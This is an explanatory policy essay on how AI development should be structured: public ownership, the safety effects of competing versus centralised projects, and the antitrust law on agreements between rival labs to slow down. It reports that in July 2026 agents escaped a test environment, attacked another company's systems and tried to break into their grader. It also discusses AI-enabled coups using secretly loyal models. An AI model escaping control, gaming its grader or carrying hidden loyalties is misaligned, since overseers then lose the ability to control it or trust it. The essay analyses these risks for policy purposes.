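*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund's value a year would give every American more than $1,000. That would take $350 billion a year. Under the bill, these payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, but fast-growing technology companies tend to pay small dividends or none, so it isn't clear where the cash would come from.

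The bill would also break companies up by requiring them to separate their AI businesses from everything else within 90 days, although AT&T needed two years for its breakup. The bill's split would do little about foreclosure, because it counts chips, data centers and models as parts of the same AI business. Google might have to separate its chips, data centers and models from its other products, but it could keep all three together.

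### Would public ownership disperse power?

The Sanders bill would take power from founders and large investors within each company, but it would also give a single commission half the votes at companies that are supposed to compete. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right research group, warns that this could lead to coordination between rivals and to favors for companies close to the White House. The paper overstates the law when it calls common ownership generally illegal, since index funds own shares in many competing companies. But an index fund rarely holds half the votes or puts its own representatives on every board.

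The bill forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates competitors' conduct. This may conflict with Sanders's aim of letting the public slow AI down. If the commission voted for the same delay at OpenAI and Anthropic, it would arguably be coordinating their conduct.

The commission's independence looks fragile too. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. A party that held all three offices would control every appointment, though no more than four of the seven members could belong to it. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump removed a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board in 2025 despite the same restriction.

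So the bill would combine private and state power more than it would disperse power. A president who gained control of the commission would have a large say in the country's main AI developers, chip designers and cloud companies. IG Farben's history suggests how useful such influence could be to a government with bad intentions. The companies' present owners are also a danger, though they at least compete with one another.

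Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass but that the broader idea of sharing AI profits had support in both parties and in the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public funds with a stake in AI. Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump also favors giving Americans a stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*.

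A fund with non-voting shares could share the companies' profits without controlling them. Norway's fund, which Sanders cites as a precedent, does vote, but it owns only a small percentage of most companies in its portfolio. Non-voting shares would address the complaint about wealth but not the one about power, since Zuckerberg would still control Meta. Congress could instead divide the votes among many funds, perhaps one for each state. A president would then have to win over dozens of funds to control the industry, but companies might find it easier to play the funds off against one another.

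## Is advanced AI safer under one supervised developer or several rivals?

Splitting an AI company adds a competitor, while a public fund with half the votes at every company could bring them all under its influence. Both changes could affect safety as well as prices. Rivals may rush and take risks to stay ahead of one another. A single developer has no one to race, but whoever controls it could use its AI to dominate everyone else.

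### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

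A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

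*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this value is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams are completely safe, but five teams choose *s* = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. Halving the enmity to *e* = 0.5 reduces the risk with five teams to 20 percent.

Armstrong and his coauthors also considered teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks when *e* is 1:

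| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 2 | Five teams, *µ* = 2 | Two teams, *µ* = 10 | Five teams, *µ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, so every kind of race is safer. More teams usually add to the danger, except when *µ* is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

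These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure *µ* or *e*. The model also makes a lone developer perfectly safe, because it assumes a team's only reason to skip precautions is to keep its place in the race. A real monopolist would have other reasons to take risks. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a profit-seeking monopolist that continues development as long as doing so would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the risk it adds. It would accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe for a 2 percent increase in profits. Two rivals go at least as far, so competition doesn't reduce the risk, but a monopolist that counts only its own losses still needs a supervisor.

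Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work.) Splitting the same total resources among more firms increases both the industry's overall speed and the risk of disaster. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's disaster, so it may as well try to win.

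Below that critical number of firms, giving each firm more resources makes a disaster less likely, because the firm can put them into safety work as well as speed. Limits on computing power could therefore make a disaster more likely in a market with few developers. The three economists also find that a cautious public developer could help in some conditions, partly by encouraging private firms to slow down.

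Some behavioral evidence supports the race argument. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race responded to their opponent's last move and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. The game leaves out the regulators, employees and customers who might restrain a real company, but the result suggests that a close rival can make people less careful.

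### Does it help to know how rivals are doing?

The 2013 model implies that developers should keep their progress secret, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind will cut corners on safety. This conclusion depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that information can raise or lower the risk. Rivals compete harder when they learn that they are close, and less when they learn that they are far apart. Openness is more likely to reduce the danger when luck plays a larger part in who wins.

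Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to hold back together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up, slow down and respond to each other over time. In this model, a firm that can hide its internal progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This seems closer to the present situation than a race in which each team chooses its precautions once, because companies do keep unreleased models and can change their plans when they learn what a competitor has done.

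### How many chances for a disaster, and for a tyrant?

Even without a race, more projects mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each project has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. With *n* projects, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each project independently has a 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one of five projects does so is about 23 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likens such gambles by competing powers to "global Russian roulette", and warns that officials may accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

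Suppose each project has a 20 percent chance of falling under the control of a would-be autocrat. With only one project, the autocrat has a 20 percent chance of controlling all of the most advanced AI. With three independent projects, the chance of controlling them all is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent.

Both calculations assume the projects are independent, but in practice they would have a lot in common. If all five projects copied one training method, and the 5 percent risk came entirely from a flaw in it, either all of them would fail or none would. The chance of a disaster would return to 5 percent, but if one happened, no project would have a sound system to help contain the damage. Similar technology may also make developers less careful. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms are more likely to rush out unsafe products when their technologies are closely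 correlated.

A government could also pressure every developer at once. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a president forces all three projects to cooperate, and each project's total risk is still 20 percent. The chance that all three fall is then about 10.1 percent, roughly 13 times the 0.8 percent chance if their risks were independent.

If one project pulls so far ahead that the others no longer matter, an autocrat needs to control only that project, so three projects offer no more protection than one. They offer less if an autocrat who controlled any one of them could seize power before the others could respond.

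| What has to go wrong | One project | Three projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least one project causes a disaster | 5% | 14% |
| An autocrat gets every project, independently | 20% | 0.8% |
| An autocrat gets every project, with shared government pressure | 20% | 10.1% |
| An autocrat gets the winner | 20% | 20% |
| An autocrat gets at least one project | 20% | 49% |

If disasters and takeovers are unrelated, one project has a 24 percent chance of ending in one or the other. With three independent projects, the chance is 15 percent if an autocrat must capture all three, but 56 percent if capturing one is enough. The case for several rivals therefore depends on whether the honest projects could stop a captured one, and on how much racing adds to the danger. If racing raised each project's risk of disaster from 5 to about 8.5 percent, three projects would be no safer than one, even if an autocrat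 had to capture all three.

### One Western project

Some people want the United States and its allies to merge their AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). (Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI.)

A single project would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson thought the benefit might be modest, because regulation could slow the companies down without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, since companies examine each other's systems and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

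The effect of centralization on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips might increase America's lead and give it time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. And if the US government had centralized AI to beat China, it might find a pause politically impossible.

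Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that one project would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, which would make both less independent. The government could require the project to sell access and submit to checks, but a monopoly could more easily stop complying than a company that needs customers to survive.

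A single AI project could have better or worse information security than several rival projects. Thieves would have fewer systems to attack, and the project could use the government's best defenses. But it would also be a more valuable target, and if it employed enough people in enough buildings, it might have more weak points than several smaller projects.

They tentatively concluded that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They said they could be wrong if, for example, the government can't secure several projects or regulate the race between them, or if China has too few chips to speed up. They put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, below 10 percent. They noted that many others put it higher, and people with higher estimates have more reason to want few projects.

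Critics replied that the analysis had neglected how each additional developer adds another chance of failure. If attack is easier than defense, one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe even if another company had built a safe one three months earlier. Davidson answered that one responsible developer could also help everyone, by finding a reliable way to make AI safe or by producing convincing evidence that the usual methods are dangerous. More projects mean more attempts at this too. But the developer would have to share what it learned, and companies tend to guard anything that gives them a commercial advantage.

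The same arithmetic applies to theft. Suppose hackers have a 50 percent chance of stealing a single project's model. If they divide their efforts among three projects and have a 33 percent chance against each, they have about a 70 percent chance of stealing at least one model. This is a strong reply if the three models are equally dangerous, but a merged project with all the chips might build a dangerous model sooner.

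Critics also argued that any regulation strict enough to stop a race would amount to centralization, because one authority would decide who could train which models. But an agency that licenses developers can delay or refuse a model without having powerful AI of its own. If it were corrupt, it would need a developer's cooperation to seize power, while the leaders of a single project would already have the technology.

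### Coups without soldiers

So far, anyone seizing power has needed many other people to obey. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this restraint, because a leader whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials would no longer have to persuade or frighten people into helping.

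A head of state might openly replace officials with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. A company's leaders might train an AI to be secretly loyal to them and then sell it to the army. Or a small group might keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan a coup, design weapons and break into computer networks.

Human refusals are useful partly because people decide separately. If a coup needs the help of 100 officers, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply is about 1 in 38,000. Officers influence one another, so the real chance would be higher. But 100 copies of one AI model may all make the same decision. If they do, and the model has a 10 percent chance of refusing, there is a 90 percent chance that all 100 comply.

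The case for trusting a single supervised developer is weaker if the developer uses AI for most of its research. Its supervisors would depend on employees to report secret orders and refuse illegal ones, and there would be fewer employees to do either.

The three researchers proposed that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and that military systems obey the law instead of an individual. They called for independent experts to test models for hidden loyalties and for strong security to stop insiders from tampering with them. They also wanted developers to give several institutions access to powerful AI and tell outsiders what their systems can do, so that no small group has abilities that nobody else knows about or can match.

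How well these measures work depends heavily on who carries them out. A president who can choose the auditors or rewrite the rules for military AI could remove a safeguard before using the system. The traditional case for separating powers applies here because a legislature or court with its own experts and its own AI would be harder to deceive. A would-be dictator would also have to trust the AI. A system powerful enough to replace an army could be dangerous to its owner if it had goals of its own. That risk might deter some people, but such a system could also endanger everyone else.

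### One trainer and many sellers

A government could choose a middle option between a monopoly and an open race by centralizing only the first stage of development. In this stage, called pretraining, developers train a model on an enormous amount of data, which takes a great many chips. They then adapt it for particular uses. Forethought suggests a project limited to pretraining and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access to the public.

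This design resembles structural separation in an industry with one natural monopoly. A single body would train models under close supervision, so no other Western developer would be racing it. Separate companies would sell the technology and compete on price and quality, while the training body couldn't sell products, lobby politicians or spend monopoly profits on influence. The design combines division with supervision, but it divides only the use of the technology, not its development.

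The training body would still control the strongest models. It would need capable AI for its own research and testing, so its staff would have access first. It could also delay sharing a model or give one seller better terms, as Live Nation's critics might expect. Supervisors would need to see what the body ran on its own computers as well as what it released. If supervision failed, the private companies could offer the public slightly older models but might be unable to resist the newest one.

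### Sharing one project among countries

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* instead proposes a single project controlled jointly by several governments. It is modeled on Intelsat, which countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites together. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban anyone else from doing the largest training runs without the project's approval.

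The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the eight other founders would together hold 15 percent. Later members could buy 23 percent, and the last 10 percent would be for countries that followed the rules. Votes would depend on shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, all nine founders together would have 67 percent, barely enough to pass a major decision without anyone else.

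The project would also divide physical control. It would encrypt its models and give each founding country a part of them. Half of its data centers would be outside the United States, and leaders from every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centers down. These measures might restrain an American president better than the votes would. They would be weakest at the American data centers, where a president could send troops to disable the switches.

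Another note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), explains why its author would accept such a complicated arrangement. If AI rapidly improved itself, the first project to reach AGI might become powerful enough to be a world government in practice. A private company would be least likely to do so, because its own government could step in. No higher government could stop a national project, so the note favors a coalition of democracies whose members could resist if one of them moved toward dictatorship. It also favors temporary rules, since nobody yet knows how to design a permanent government for a world with AGI.

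The plan would leave most of the world's people with little say, and countries outside it might try to steal its models or attack its data centers. The author worried that the project would be bureaucratic and hold more power than well-regulated private companies would. After writing the plan, the author became more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seemed more likely to make AI safe. An international project would divide supervision among its members but leave only one developer, so it would offer little protection if they all made the same mistake or followed the United States too readily.

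### Licensing several developers

Forethought's other suggestion is to keep several developers and require them to get a central body's approval before they train much more capable AI. The government could also require the leading developer to sell cheap access to models close to its best. Or it could make that developer sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one, which would limit the developer's lead.

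This design combines division with supervision more fully than the others, because both the companies and the regulator could restrain a developer that tried to seize power. It also addresses the race directly, which a breakup alone would not. But sharing weights gives thieves more places to steal them from and gives careless developers a better starting point. The approval body would have to see models before release, since a company could otherwise race in secret.

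Licensed rivals seem the better choice while several companies have similar capabilities and a regulator can still inspect them. A single project would be better if one mistake by any developer could be fatal and no agency could prevent rivals from making it. Even then, the project would need supervisors with their own technical staff and the power to shut it down. This oversight would be far easier to set up before the project's AI can replace its employees.

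## Should rival AI companies be allowed to agree to slow down?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program grading their test. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, this was the first time a major AI developer had verifiably lost control of a model in such a test. OpenAI paused some of its training afterward.

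A developer that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, as the race models predict. That month, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in which they complained of "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. One way is a pacing agreement, in which rival developers agree to limit how fast they build more capable models. But antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to limit competition.

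### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents like those in the July incident could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He thought that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

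1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step could break antitrust law. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would need government support, and a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request to let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Such limits could cover the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI.

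Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that he agreed on the need for pacing. He promised to admit independent evaluators too, according to Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed its general direction, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios story reprinted by Ya Libnan. So the heads of four rival companies had publicly supported a slower pace, but the only specific promise any of them had made was to let evaluators in.

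### Why a safety pact looks like a cartel

In any other industry, people would call such an announcement a cartel, according to Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026). The incentives are similar. Suppose the island's two cement firms, which earn $211 a week each when they compete, agree to make 20 tons each instead of 26.67. The price returns to $60, and each firm earns $300. If one of them secretly goes back to 26.67 tons, it earns $389 and the other earns $167. Both firms earn more under the agreement than when they compete, but each can earn even more by breaking it while the other complies. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI developers.

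The cement agreement costs customers $622 a week and benefits only the two firms. A pacing agreement would also make customers wait longer for better products, but it might protect everyone from a disaster. It might protect the companies' profits as well, and a judge would find it hard to tell which purpose mattered more.

American courts usually treat a plain agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal "per se", as they do price fixing, whatever its benefits. If a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, they instead apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. The law firm Holland & Knight expects the choice between these standards to decide any case about a pacing agreement. It thinks a court would view a joint promise to slow down much less favorably than joint safety research by companies that set their own schedules.

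Safety has been a poor defense in antitrust cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so an industry couldn't defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

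The college football case of 1984 is slightly more encouraging for the companies. The limit on televised games plainly restricted output, but the Court still weighed its benefits, because teams can't have a league without agreeing on some rules. The association lost anyway. AI developers could similarly argue that a slowdown can't work unless they all join it. Judges tend to want experience with a practice before they condemn it outright, and no American court has ruled on a pacing agreement. But even under the rule of reason, courts look for benefits to competition, such as a better product. A smaller risk of catastrophe for people who never bought the product may not count.

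### Sharing findings, agreeing on tests and agreeing on speed

Much safety cooperation would not limit output at all, so the legal risk depends on what the companies do together.

| What rivals do | Example | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | One developer warns the others about a trick that defeats its safeguards | Low, if they leave out prices, plans and release dates |
| Agree on tests | Several developers measure hacking ability in the same way | Moderate, especially if the test shuts out smaller rivals |
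| Agree on speed | All of them promise not to train a larger model before July | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |

The closest precedent for sharing findings is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity from the Justice Department and the FTC. They said that companies could probably share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns, if they designed the exchange properly. The statement is a useful model for reports of AI incidents and weaknesses, according to an analysis published by Mondaq. But the statement didn't cover exchanges about output or business plans, so it gives little guidance on release dates or the pace of development.

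The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a 1984 law on joint research, also gives some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to the joint ventures it covers. If the partners notify the government, anyone who wins a case against them can recover only actual damages rather than triple damages. A shared laboratory that developed tests for deception in AI models could qualify. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research, and a pacing agreement would have to do that to slow anyone down.

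Companies can also use safety tests against competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical pipe packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic pipe out of its model code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to them. AI companies could similarly exclude smaller competitors with a test that only the largest developers could afford to run.

A test can also become a limit on how fast companies develop AI. Holland & Knight describes a checkpoint at which any model that could hack well enough would need certain safety certificates before its developer could continue. Rivals that agreed only on how to measure hacking could each still decide how to respond to the result, but a joint promise to stop would again fall into the riskiest category.

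Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Customers and state attorneys general could still sue after a favorable letter, although a judge might find the letter persuasive. Woodward's office took part in the Live Nation settlement, so its approval may not reassure people who worry about corporate influence.

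### The dispute over an exemption

AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrower, covering joint safety standards. Senators were working on the idea before he published his essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year. But by the start of December, Congress had passed no new law in response to the companies' appeals, according to Ya Libnan.

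Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, suspected that the leading companies wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September. Lina Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing laws already covered dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Joe Biden, said that legitimate safety work needed no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request a ruse.

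Khan and Kanter have a strong case on sharing findings, and probably on shared tests. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, likewise thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Agreeing to slow down is a different matter. Kanter also said AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. That is true of a company willing to fall behind, but it doesn't help if each company would slow down only if the others did. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection.

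Amodei has replied to the charge of self-interest mainly by asking for rules that would bind his own company. He notes that Anthropic supported regulation even when critics accused it of regulatory capture. In his second essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. His plan would therefore favor Anthropic less than a simple exemption would, but a rule that binds a large company can still hurt its smaller rivals more.

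### The subscribers' lawsuit

AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the four companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The users filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, on September 18, according to Hetzscholdt's *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (2026). AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) says the alleged slowdown could harm paying subscribers. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published on November 8, describes the suit as new and reports no ruling.

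The users will have to prove that an agreement existed, because rivals can lawfully reach the same opinion at the same time. Altman was talking about evaluators, who don't limit anyone's output, when he said "we will do the same," even though it sounds like an acceptance. Amodei had also written that joint limits would need government support, which suggests he didn't think he had a deal.

Harm will also be hard to show, because Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay and two more in November. The case looks weak on the public evidence, though the companies' private messages could strengthen it. It could still discourage lawful cooperation, since a company that lost might have to pay three times the damages.

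### Anthropic's six weeks

A company that slows down on its own needs no exemption, because it isn't agreeing with anyone. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

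The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a much longer pause, has estimated how much difference these measures would make. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median results:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
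| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months before the first milestone; 3.5–5 months before the second |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. Even so, 2 to 3 days is only 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the company can use that progress in January. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model and keeps the best systems from being used to build their successors. All these figures are uncertain, and the last row assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

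Outsiders also can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. In October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed a training run for more than a month. That disclosure makes the delay more likely to be real, because a false statement to investors could have legal consequences, but it doesn't show that rivals will follow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

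### A private agreement under an exemption

An antitrust exemption would let several companies adopt the same delay, and they could probably agree on one faster than Congress could pass a detailed law. But the agreement would bind only the companies that signed it. The largest developers would write its terms, and a general exemption might also protect discussions that were more about profits than safety.

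Congress could reduce these dangers by requiring officials to attend the companies' talks. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can already authorize competitors to make certain voluntary agreements for national defense. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and officials supervise the companies' meetings. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies during the pandemic. Nobody has tested the power on an agreement to slow an industry down.

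It would also need a willing president. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's first essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The companies signed an accord at the White House on September 29, but Ya Libnan describes it as a voluntary promise to police themselves.

Evaluators could tell the companies whether a rival was cheating, which would make an agreement easier to keep. But the evaluators would have little power of their own. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because banks listen to those supervisors for fear of government penalties. The evaluators may also lack independence. Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's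 AI Cartel*.

### A limit set by government

Amodei thinks regulation is the most effective method, since it covers companies that don't want to cooperate. Regulation also largely avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law haven't agreed with each other to restrict output. Competitors may lobby for such a law together, as the railways did when they sought laws against the truckers.

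*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to build the next one, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block a model's training or release if the risk was unacceptable.

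David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls this regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs more easily. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a startup with $100 million would spend 20 percent. Congress could exempt small developers, but some safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. A threshold based on a model's capability would make more sense than one based on its developer's size, though capability would be harder to measure.

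Enforcing a slowdown requires seeing inside the companies. The New Indian Express notes that satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators working inside the companies could tell the difference, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not yet given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could require that access and punish companies that refused it, which would be hard to do through a private agreement.

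American law would not bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. A modest American slowdown would give them less to copy, so the United States could probably slow down alone and stay ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.
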